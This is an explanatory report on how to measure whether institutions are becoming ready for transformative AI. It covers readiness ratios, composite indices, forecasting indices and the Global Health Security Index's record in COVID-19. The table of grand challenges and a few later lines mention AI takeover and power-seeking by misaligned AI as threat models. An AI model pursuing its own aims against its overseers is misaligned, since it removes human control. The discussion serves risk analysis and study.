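# Measuring whether civilization is becoming more ready for transformative AI

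## What it means for a civilization to be ready

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Because the term is defined by this effect, a system could qualify without resembling a human mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match skilled people at nearly all cognitive work, though definitions differ slightly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) requires performance above the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) defines AGI as a system that can rapidly learn to do as well as an intelligent person at nearly all intellectual tasks, and superintelligence as one that does far better.

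Readiness is the ability of institutions and defences to meet the demands that transformative AI will place on them. Institutions include governments, courts, treaties and companies. Defences include vaccines, secure software and the means to spot a new pathogen early. People worried that institutions and defences might lag behind technology long before modern AI. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann asked of technology in general, "Can we produce the required adjustments with the necessary speed?" His most hopeful answer was that people had come through similar tests before, after varying amounts of trouble. For AI, his question splits into two that evidence can help answer: whether the world's readiness has improved, and whether more time before transformative AI arrives would improve it.

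### Ready for what?

A civilization can be ready for some challenges and not others, just as a city can be prepared for floods but not for earthquakes. Assessing readiness for transformative AI therefore starts with identifying the challenges it could bring. The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse have drawn up a broad list of them.

Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the models' efficiency about tenfold. Together, these meant that the number of AI workers of a given ability that developers could run was growing about 25-fold a year. If that growth continues until AI does as much research as people do, total research effort will from then on grow at a rate closer to AI's than to humans'. MacAskill and Moorhouse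 think this would likely produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years, though some fields would speed up more than others. Mathematics and computer science would speed up most, and fields that wait on slow experiments, such as drug development, would speed up least.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate how such a pace would affect decisions by imagining the years 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. In a variant, technology keeps to its historical dates but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This version isolates the difficulty better, because people, elections and agencies would not speed up along with research. Their small real example is from 2020, when the US drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech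 vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly because the rules required at least 15 days' public notice.

In such a decade, people would have to make many decisions in quick succession about what the paper calls "grand challenges", developments whose handling significantly affects the value of present and future life. The table lists all ten, with the paper's reason for starting early on each where it gives one.

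| Challenge | What it might look like | Why start early |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems with aims of their own disempower the people trying to control them | Comes before AI can help |
| Highly destructive technologies | Engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones, far larger nuclear arsenals | Comes before AI can help |
| Concentration of power | A ruler replaces soldiers and officials with obedient AI | Comes early, and chances to prevent it close |
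| Value lock-in | A regime staffed by AI never loses its supporters' loyalty | Chances to act close |
| AI agents and digital minds | Disputes over who pays for an agent's harm, and whether AI systems have rights | Chances to act close |
| Space governance | One country takes the solar system's resources first | Chances to act close |
| New competitive pressures | Countries that cut corners on safety overtake those that do not | Chances to act close |
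| Epistemic disruption | Cheap tailored persuasion, or a public that stops believing good evidence | Comes before AI can help |
| Abundance | Enormous wealth, which may reach only a few | – |
| Unknown unknowns | Discoveries that nobody has yet imagined | – |

### What cannot wait for better AI

An obvious reply to a list like this is that alignment is the only thing worth preparing for. If superintelligence is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend, it will take over and the other nine entries will not matter. If it is aligned, it can deal with the other nine far better than people can.

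*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concedes that some preparation can wait. Searching by hand for new drugs makes little sense if AI will soon search much faster. Preparing now for nanotechnology and techniques for reshaping human preferences has limited value because they will probably come late. But some challenges will arrive before AI can help with them. For example, a group could seize a country with moderately capable AI, and the superintelligence that came later would then answer to that group. In the paper's view, this danger comes sooner than AI takeover, because AI systems that assist willing humans start with whatever power those humans already hold.

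In other cases, the chance to deal with a challenge comes before the challenge itself. New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not shorten that by much. Political terms also last years, so the people in charge at the critical moment may have taken office well before it. Precedents last too, and the last significant international agreement on outer space has stood effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years.

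MacAskill and Moorhouse's strongest example is an agreement between the United States and China that whichever reaches superintelligence first will share the world's resources. While neither knows who will win, both have reason to sign, because a guaranteed 20% of those resources is worth more to either than a 20% chance of all of them. Once one has won, it no longer has a reason to sign, and better AI cannot bring back that uncertainty. The agreement would also depend on the winner keeping its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making the promise credible would be very hard.

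Help may also exist but not reach the people who need it. When the paper came out in March 2025, British and American civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the best AI models available to the public.

What a measure of readiness should cover depends on how far one accepts all this. Progress in alignment and little else needs tracking if one rejects it, but anyone who accepts it has to look at institutions as well. They also cannot work from a checklist, because the last entry in the table is for problems nobody has foreseen and is blank by definition. The authors therefore favour improving decision-making in general, which would help even with those problems.

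Four general abilities bear on many of the entries. State capacity is a government's ability to learn what is happening, decide what to do, and do it. International coordination lets rivals avoid a race that none of them wants. Verification means checking whether a party is keeping an agreement instead of trusting that it is, and the bargain between the United States and China lacks it. Institutional epistemics is how well institutions form true beliefs, forecast, and correct their mistakes. Biosecurity is narrower, but engineered pathogens are among the most concrete dangers on the list, and the defences against them can be counted.

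Disaster researchers divide the subject differently, and most attempts at measurement use their terms. Vulnerability is how badly a given shock would hurt a society. Crowded, poorly ventilated buildings, for example, make a society more vulnerable to an epidemic. Coping capacity is the resources a society has to respond to a shock and recover from it, such as spare hospital beds. Adaptive capacity is the policies and habits that let a society change before later shocks, such as rewriting its plans after each outbreak and funding them.

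### Absolute and relative readiness

Absolute readiness is simply how much institutions and defences can do. Relative readiness is that amount divided by the demands AI makes at the time. Write *R* for readiness and *D* for demands, and suppose that they grow at yearly rates *g* and *d*. After *t* years the ratio *R*/*D* stands at

((1 + *g*) / (1 + *d*))^*t*

times its starting value. Take readiness growing 5% a year and demands growing 30%, both rates invented for the purpose. After three years readiness has risen by about 16% and demands have risen by about 120%. The ratio is (1.05/1.30)³, or about 53% of where it began. Throughout those three years an honest annual survey of institutions would have reported steady improvement.

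So the first question, whether readiness has improved, can have two correct answers. Some developers worry openly about the less favorable one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how AI is speeding up the company's own research and warns that progress in alignment and safety may not keep pace.

The same formula helps with the question about time. If the growth of demands is halved to 15% while readiness keeps growing at 5%, the ratio still falls, but more slowly, reaching 76% after three years. If demands stop growing altogether, the ratio rises to 116% over the same period, provided that readiness keeps growing during the stop. Much of the dispute over delay is about whether it would, since people may prepare for AI largely because they can see it advancing.

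"More time" can also mean either that the period of fastest change starts later or that it unfolds more slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists three ways to slow that period: a leading country could build a large enough lead to proceed cautiously, regulators could require tests before release, or the period could begin sooner. Faster progress on algorithms today would leave less room for sudden improvement in software later, which would lower the peak rate of change. Someone who accepts this reasoning wants the period to last longer but may oppose delaying its start.

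### How fast the demands are growing

Nobody measures the demands directly. What researchers can measure is the pace of AI itself, and the recent figures are steep.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest way to reach set scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Prices fall fastest just after a level of performance first appears, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. People building defences therefore have little time before a new capability becomes affordable to more than a few well-funded groups.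 Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market and that their numbers should not be read as exact.

Supply is growing as well. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The 2.6 and the 13 are close to the 2.5 and the 10 that MacAskill and Moorhouse multiplied together in 2025. The match is loose, since prices also reflect cheaper chips and thinner profit margins, but the newer figures do not show their estimate to be too high.

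EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's November 2026 estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise can't be attributed to ability alone. In September, the company counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organization, but it found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

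METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The earlier pace is that of March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The twofold estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

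The thirteenfold, 4.6-fold and twofold figures all describe roughly the same stretch of progress, but none of them is the *d* in the formula. A price is evidence of who can obtain a capability, and the share of research that agents complete is evidence of how soon the next capability will come. Neither can be converted into an amount of work for a regulator or a hospital. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes the abilities that matter to AI research as harder to measure than before.

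Neither readiness nor the demands on it has a natural unit. Lewis (2026) makes this point about AI in *General capability*. Measuring how much better one model is than another requires a scale on which each step means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming, and no such scale exists for AI capability. Benchmarks can usually rank two models, but they cannot measure how far apart the models are. Dividing readiness by demands also requires scales with a true zero. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten, because Celsius's zero point is arbitrary, and it is hard to say what zero readiness would be.

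Rankings alone would be enough if only readiness or only demands were rising while the other stayed constant. When both rise, rankings cannot show whether the ratio of readiness to demands is rising or falling. One solution is to narrow the question until both can be measured in the same unit, often time. For example, the weeks a government needs to act on a warning can be compared with the weeks before a dangerous capability becomes cheap. Most existing readiness indices score institutions and leave out demands.

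## How readiness is turned into a number

Researchers can't observe readiness directly, so they use indicators, which are observable things that stand in for it. The number of spare hospital beds, for example, can stand in for a country's ability to treat people in an epidemic. A composite index combines several indicators into one score. To build one, researchers define the concept, draw the causal chain that leads to harm, choose indicators along that chain, put them on one scale, weight them and combine them. Every step requires judgement, most of which isn't visible in the final score.

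### From a concept to indicators

AI developers routinely test what a model can do, but the danger also depends on the society around the model. A model that is good at finding software flaws threatens a country more if its hospitals are slow to patch their software. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to measure this part of the risk. They took three categories from disaster research (vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity) and suggested indicators in each for two dangers.

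| Category | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services, number and severity of attacks | Population health and density, extremist groups, access to weapons materials |
| Coping capacity | Incident response, security professionals, patching rates | Emergency plans, trained medics, stockpiles of medicines |
| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists, security standards | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA, long-term emergency planning |

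Vulnerability and coping capacity overlap. A health system's ordinary capacity counts towards vulnerability and its emergency response towards coping capacity, but the same nurses may provide both, so an index that adds the two can count them twice. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society did nothing in response. That would have removed the overlap, but they decided that harm would be too hard to measure.

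The causal chain shows which indicators belong in such a table. For an engineered pathogen to do great harm, someone must want to use it, obtain the knowledge and materials, and make and release it, and the outbreak must then spread faster than the health system can contain it. Indicators can be chosen for each of these links. For example, screening DNA orders makes the materials harder to get, and stockpiled medicines help with containment. An indicator that bears on none of the links should be left out, even if the data are easy to find. Gandhi and colleagues call their own selection indicative and want later versions to justify each choice. Some of their indicators are loose proxies, such as the number of GitHub users in a country, which they suggest as a measure of its supply of security professionals even though many people who share code on GitHub have nothing to do with security.

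### Putting indicators on one scale

Hospital beds and patching rates come in different units, so the builder has to convert them before combining them. A common method gives the worst country 0 and the best country 100:

score = 100 × (country's value − worst value) / (best value − worst value)

Suppose an index scores the worst country 0 and the best 100. If the worst can test 200 samples a day for a new virus and the best 2,200, a country that can test 1,000 scores 40. A year later that country can test 1,200, but the best can test 4,200 and the worst can still test only 200, so its score drops to 25. If the index had kept the first year's end points, the score would have risen to 50. An index that resets its end points with each edition shows how countries compare with one another, but it can hide improvement by all of them.

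Gandhi and colleagues ran into a related problem when they tried their framework on Australia. They had no definition of an ideal state and no scores for other countries, so they could not tell whether Australia's performance was good enough, and they did not attempt an overall score. Using public data, they did find several things Australia could improve, including its medical stockpiles, its screening of purchases of chemical and biological materials, and its government's adherence to good cybersecurity practice. Many of their sources were rankings, which show only whether Australia does better than other countries. They took some of their biology data from the Global Health Security Index, which ranks countries' preparedness for epidemics and publishes its component scores, but they found no cybersecurity index with usable component scores.

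One possible baseline is the threat. If planners estimate that an outbreak would require 10 million courses of a drug and the stockpile holds 2 million, the score is 20. Zero then means no drug and 100 means enough, whatever other countries have. This baseline also puts readiness and demand in the same unit. The hard part becomes the estimate, which planners would have to revise as AI changed what attackers could do. The Australian trial measured a single point in time and included no such estimates.

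### Weighting and combining the scores

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the world scores 80 for state capacity, 70 for international coordination, 60 for verification, 75 for institutional learning and 10 for biosecurity. There are three simple ways to combine these scores with equal weights. The arithmetic mean adds them and divides by five. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fifth root. The minimum is the lowest score.

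| Rule | Original scores | First four rise by 5 each | Only biosecurity rises by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 59 | 63 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | about 48 | about 51 | about 52 |
| Minimum | 10 | 10 | 15 |

Under the arithmetic mean, a government should improve the four strong domains, because 20 points of progress count for more than 5. Under the geometric mean, it should choose the 5 points in biosecurity. The value of a small gain is then inversely proportional to the starting score, so one more point in biosecurity is worth eight times as much as one more point in state capacity. Under the minimum rule, work on the four strong domains has no value while biosecurity has the lowest score.

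The right rule for combining the scores depends on how failures in the domains lead to disaster. If each score is the percentage chance that a domain will hold under pressure, and the five chances are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.1, or about 2.5%. That is the chance of avoiding disaster if any single failure would cause it. If the domains are backups for one another and any one of them is enough, the chance is about 99.5%. The arithmetic mean of the scores is 59, which is far from both results.

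The arithmetic mean is the wrong choice when one weak domain can undermine the rest. The geometric mean ranks situations in the same order as the product of each domain's chance of holding, so it suits cases where every domain must hold. However, it needs a true zero. If a scale gives the worst country in a domain 0, that country's overall score is 0 however well it does in other domains. The minimum suits cases where an opponent looks for the weakest point and attacks it, but a mistake in measuring one domain becomes a mistake in the whole index.

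Domains of readiness combine in different ways. A treaty that nobody can verify may be worth little, so coordination and verification behave roughly like factors in a product. A capable government can partly make up for poor forecasting by reacting quickly. But neither a treaty on computing power nor a well-run ministry can replace the capacity to vaccinate people. Because an average can hide such a weakness, an index of readiness for transformative AI should at least report its lowest domain score next to its average.

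Weights raise a similar issue. In an arithmetic mean, they determine how large a gain in one component offsets a loss in another. If biosecurity has twice the weight of coordination, a loss of 5 points in biosecurity cancels out a gain of 10 in coordination. Any weighted average implies a trade of this kind, though few index builders would defend this one if asked directly.

*The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) scores 31 jurisdictions on how prepared they are for the possibility that AI systems could feel pleasure or suffer, which is a small part of readiness for transformative AI. It follows the OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre's ten-step checklist for composite indices. It gives a weight of 20% each to law and policy and to the preparedness of professions such as medicine and law, and 15% each to institutional engagement, research, public discussion and adaptive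 capacity. Language models scored each jurisdiction against written criteria, and reviewers then corrected the scores over several rounds.

The United Kingdom scored highest with 49 out of 100, followed by the European Union with about 47 and the United States with about 45. The average was 33, and no jurisdiction reached the 60 points that count as moderately prepared. Every jurisdiction scored higher on research (average 50) than on professional readiness (average 17).

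Because of that gap, it matters how the category scores are combined. Rost used the arithmetic mean and acknowledges that it may overstate readiness by letting a high research score offset low scores for the professions. Switching to the geometric mean moved jurisdictions by only about one place on average, with Italy moving most, from 24th to 29th. The scores themselves change more, and they matter more than the ranking to someone asking whether the world is prepared. Calculated from the rounded category scores, the United Kingdom's score drops from about 48 to 43 and the Netherlands' from about 32 to 24.

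Changing the weights also had little effect on the ranking. Equal weights gave a ranking that had a correlation of 0.995 with the original, because scores in the six categories rise and fall together. A single factor accounts for 71% of their variation. Countries that prepare well in one respect may do so in all of them, or a language model with a good general impression of a country might give it higher scores in every category. Changing the weights cannot distinguish between these explanations. Rost plans to have several people score the jurisdictions independently for the next edition.

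A larger problem was that the models gave the same places different scores in different rounds. For the 15 jurisdictions with at least three rounds of scoring, the standard deviation between rounds averaged 4.4 points. The Netherlands' scores ranged from 30 to 50, and the highest would have beaten the United Kingdom's winning score. Rost therefore recommends reading the broad tiers and treating small differences within them as possible noise. Comparisons over time need the same caution, because a country could gain 4 points between editions without having done anything.

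### What the established indices measure

The best-known AI readiness indices were built to answer different questions from this report's. Rost lists the AI Preparedness Index of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which measures economic preparedness by rating 174 countries on their digital infrastructure, human capital and regulation. A country with fast internet and skilled workers will score well on the first two whether or not anyone there could contain a dangerous AI system.

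The consultancy Oxford Insights publishes the Government AI Readiness Index. Earlier editions rated how ready governments were to use AI in public services. For the 2025 edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) changed the question to "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?" They rated 195 countries on 69 indicators in six groups: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. Resilience comes closest to readiness for transformative AI because it includes preparing for new safety and security risks, though it also covers social, economic and environmental disruption. Governance is also relevant, but countries score well on infrastructure, adoption and development mostly by having and using AI.

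Some of those indicators arguably belong with the demands in the ratio of readiness to demands. More computing capacity and a stronger AI industry help a government use AI, but they also speed up the changes it has to cope with. An index that adds them to resilience can therefore rise while readiness falls relative to demands. A country can also move up the rankings with weak defences. The Philippines rose seven places to 49th despite low scores on infrastructure and resilience (Cruz, 2025, *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*).

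Such rankings are a poor way to track change over time, as China's case shows. China rose from 23rd in 2024 to 8th in the 2025 edition, but Oxford Insights had changed both the question and the indicators in between. It also published the 2025 edition twice, with China 6th in the December version that Cruz reported and 8th in the January version that replaced it. Iida and colleagues think even 6th place understates China's abilities, because outsiders can see little of what its government does with AI. Ranks also cannot show whether the world as a whole is improving, because the average rank among 195 countries is always 98.

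The indices also rank some countries differently. The Netherlands is 7th in the Oxford Insights index but 19th in the Sentience Readiness Index, which Rost attributes mainly to weak institutional engagement and policy. Mexico is 15th in the Sentience Readiness Index because it has the highest policy score of any country, but it is outside the top 50 in most general indices. Some difference is expected when indices measure different things. The Dutch gap is weaker evidence of such a difference than it looks, because the Netherlands' score varied the most when Rost repeated the scoring.

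### A forecast in place of a measurement

The AGI Readiness Index from Metaculus, an online platform where people estimate the probability of future events, combines forecasts on several questions into a number from −100 to 100 (Hickman, 2025, *Announcing Indexes*). Each question has a weight that reflects how informative it is and a sign that shows whether a yes is good or bad news.

The questions came from a workshop in November 2024 at The Curve, an AI conference. Participants had to assume that AGI would arrive in 2030 and name three things they would ask an oracle about the world just before then. They debated the suggestions, cut them to eight, and each distributed ten points among those. A public list of AI safety incidents tied for first with legislation requiring transparency, outside audits and compliance with companies' own policies on scaling up AI safely.

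Metaculus displays the index's current value and weights on a page that changes with the forecasts. The values in Hickman's sample chart are made up for illustration, so they are no guide to where the index stands. Forecasts on individual questions are more useful, and most of them are gloomy:

- In June 2026, 51 forecasters gave an 11% chance of a yes to Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other frontier lab*, which concerns joint safety research at the start of 2030.
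- For sandman's *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* (2025), where a yes is bad news, the probability rose from 60% in October 2025 to 75% in June 2026.
- Metaculus' *Will the US government maintain a public list of incidents* (2025), which matches one of the workshop's two top choices, stood at 50% in October 2025.
- A global mechanism for sharing AI's benefits before 2030 had a 0.5% chance in October 2025, according to a forecast listed beside AABoyles' *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (2020). The workshop's list included a treaty on the same subject.

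A simple formula that fits Hickman's description turns a probability *p* into 100 × (2*p* − 1) and reverses the sign when a yes is bad news. It converts the four forecasts to −78, −50, 0 and −99, which average about −57. This average is an illustration, not the official value. If all eight questions had equal weight, the other four could put the full index anywhere between −78 and +22. With the same weighting, the second forecast's rise from 60% to 75% would by itself lower the index by almost 4 points.

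Such a number is a forecast of readiness in 2030, not a measure of readiness today. Suppose forecasters are already sure that the United States will create an incident list in 2028. Creating the list will make the country better prepared, but the index will not move. If they are unsure, the index may rise as soon as a senator announces a convincing plan for the list, before the list exists. Because good forecasters include expected progress in their estimates, the index can stay flat while readiness steadily improves, and it rises when the outlook improves more than they expected.

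Following the workshop's prompt, participants assumed that AGI would arrive in 2030, but the forecasts also cover futures in which AGI is still far off. A government that sees AGI coming might act very differently from one that does not. To measure how ready the world would be if AGI arrived in 2030, Metaculus would have to ask for forecasts conditional on that.

### Choosing indicators by the value of their information

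A global scheme for sharing AI's benefits might matter a great deal, but forecasters give it only a 0.5% chance of existing by 2030, so watching for it will probably teach them nothing. An indicator is useful only if its outcome is uncertain and could change someone's mind.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a method. It defines a question's value of information as how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their belief. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10%. One possible event has a 1% chance of happening and would raise that estimate to 40%. Another has a 50% chance and would raise the estimate to 15% if it happened and lower it to 5% if not. The expected change is about 0.6 percentage points for the first event and 5 for the second. Although the first event would be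 far more shocking, the second is the better indicator by a factor of about eight.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would substantially change the estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening. From these answers the researchers wrote 75 yes-or-no questions with clear criteria for the answer. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their estimate of extinction risk would change if it did or didn't happen.

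To test the method, the researchers compared 13 of the new questions with the 10 AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions due for an answer by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative (*p* = 0.025). For those due between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant. The best new question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and the response being ineffective, achieved 6.3% of the maximum possible value, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

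These forecasters' answers suggest that popularity is a poor way to choose indicators, but there were only eight forecasters, and they had to make quick judgements about unlikely events decades away. The indicators the method finds also depend on which outcome the researchers choose. Because they chose extinction, many of the top questions track what AI does, such as seeking power or making extinction-level pathogens feasible, and provide little information about how well institutions would respond. An index of readiness would need a different outcome, such as whether governments contain the first serious AI incident.

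Hickman credits this work as a partial inspiration for the Metaculus index, which skips the time-consuming conditional forecasts and lets the creators of an index choose weights by intuition. This makes an index much quicker to build, but its weights are untested. McCaslin and colleagues' ratings are also untested, because the first of their questions won't resolve until 2030. Only then can anyone check whether forecasters change their minds as much as they predicted.

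## Whether preparedness scores predict performance in a crisis

One way to test whether an index measures readiness is to compare scores published before a crisis with performance during it. Nobody can do this yet for transformative AI, but COVID-19 made it possible for pandemic preparedness. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index on 24 October 2019, about two months before China reported the first cluster of COVID-19 cases.

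### What the index scored and what early studies found

The index covered 195 countries. According to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*, assessors used public information to answer 140 questions about each country and grouped the answers into 34 indicators and six categories. Five categories cover preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding to them, treating the sick and complying with international norms. The sixth, risk environment, covers wider conditions such as political stability, infrastructure and government effectiveness. The average score was 40.2 out of 100, and NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) warned that no country was fully prepared.

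The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* compares these scores with South Korea's 70.2, Singapore's 58.7 and New Zealand's 54.0.

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared both scores with deaths per million people in the first half of 2020. If preparedness saves lives, the correlation should be negative. For the Global Health Security index it was +0.31, so countries with higher scores had, if anything, more deaths. For the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary review run by the World Health Organization (WHO), it was +0.37. The two scores had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, so agreement between indexes is little evidence that either predicts performance. By October 2020 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board,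 an independent watchdog, had concluded that "current measures of preparedness are not predictive", according to The Independent Panel's *Monitoring Pandemic Readiness* (2025).

These early comparisons had several weaknesses. A country that tests few people and registers few deaths will report few COVID-19 deaths. Well-prepared countries also tend to have older populations, which the virus hit hardest. And results from the first months did not hold for the whole pandemic. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom and found a correlation of +0.52 early on, none by the end of 2020, and −0.55 by July 2021.

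### How far better data rescue the index

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both undercounting and age in 183 countries. They used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected without a pandemic, for 2020 and 2021. To adjust for age, they divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. The correlation between the index and excess mortality was +0.11 before the age adjustment and −0.39 after it. With national income held constant, a country that scored five points higher on the index had a ratio about 0.21 lower. The world average ratio was 1.79.

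That is a real reversal, but a correlation of −0.39 means the index accounts for only about 15% of the variation between countries. The correlation also depends on which estimates of excess deaths are used. Many countries lack complete death records, so researchers fill the gaps with models. Ledesma and colleagues used the model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington. When they switched to estimates from WHO or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths, the relationship disappeared, and only the risk environment category was still associated with lower mortality. NTI, whose staff were among the co-authors, announced the study under the title *New Study Shows Robust Pandemic Preparedness Strongly Linked to Lower COVID-19 Mortality*, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

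A later analysis with the same lead author, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, separates the effects of the two corrections. It compares death rates 300 days after each country's first case, again holding income constant. A score ten points higher on the index was associated with 3% more reported deaths. After correction for undercounting, it was associated with 7% fewer deaths, and after adjustment for age as well, with 10% fewer. Undercounting therefore accounts for most of the error in the early studies. Even the last figure is borderline, with a confidence interval that runs from 19% fewer deaths to no difference.

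Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index*, analysed 47 islands and 142 other jurisdictions separately, using the 2019 index scores and controlling for income and corruption. Outside the islands, a jurisdiction with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people could expect about 27 fewer if it scored ten points higher. Among islands, scores did not predict excess deaths. Islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000, compared with 193 elsewhere, probably because many could close their borders, an ability the index hardly measures.

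The longest-standing objection is that the scores may reflect national wealth. Rich countries score higher on the index, and they also have better hospitals, got vaccines sooner and can afford to pay people to stay at home. Dieleman, Murray and colleagues (2024), in *Assessments of the performance of pandemic preparedness measures*, insisted that any test must properly account for national income. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, did so by splitting 59 countries into advanced and emerging economies. Across all 59, higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. Within each group, the relationship was weaker and in most years not statistically significant. Splitting such a small sample makes a real effect hard to detect, so this doesn't prove that preparedness was useless. But it is what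 one would expect if the index largely measured how developed a country is.

Countries rated as better prepared appeared to do worse mostly because they counted their deaths more completely. Researchers still disagree about whether the score predicts much that income alone would not.

### The Lancet analysis and the role of trust

The largest negative result comes from Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, published in *The Lancet*. They studied 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021 and measured infection rates separately from the share of infected people who died, since death rates combine the two. They first adjusted both measures for things governments can't quickly change, including income, population density, and age or climate. Then they tested 28 factors that policy might influence. Neither the Global Health Security Index, nor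 the Joint External Evaluation, nor any component of either was associated with fewer infections or a lower fatality rate. Joseph Dieleman, a co-author, said in Devex's *How did pandemic preparedness measures get it so wrong?* that the team had tried hard to find a relationship in the data.

Trust predicted infections better than preparedness scores did. Countries where more people say that most others can be trusted had fewer infections, and so did countries with more trust in government. If the associations are causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in other people would have cut infections worldwide by 40% (with an uncertainty interval of 24% to 51%). The same change in trust in government would have cut them by 13% (6% to 18%). More trusting countries also vaccinated more of their people, which is one way trust could have reduced infections. Trust had no clear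 relationship with the share of infected people who died.

Trust between people is low where inequality and corruption are high, so a comparison of countries at one time can't separate the effect of trust from the effects of the other two. Some countries also had no trust data. Bollyky and colleagues describe their work as exploratory, and the background factors they adjusted for left about 61% of the variation in infections unexplained.

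Their result and that of Ledesma and colleagues look contradictory, but the two teams measured different outcomes and adjusted for income differently. Ledesma and colleagues studied excess deaths, while Bollyky and colleagues studied infections and fatality rates. Bollyky and colleagues removed whatever income could explain from the outcome and then compared the remainder with the index. Because rich countries score higher, this procedure attributes to wealth anything that wealth and preparedness explain together. Ledesma and colleagues put both into one equation, which favors the index more. The choice of method also affects the results for individual items. Government effectiveness had the strongest correlation with low mortality of any item Ledesma and colleagues tested (−0.60), yet Bollyky and colleagues found no significant association between it and either of their outcomes, so index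 weights based on one study would differ from weights based on the other.

### Why a high score can mislead

Bollyky and colleagues point out that the makers of these indices meant them to find gaps in a country's capacity, not to predict outcomes. That is a fair defence of the makers, but finding gaps is only useful if filling them improves how a country does in a crisis.

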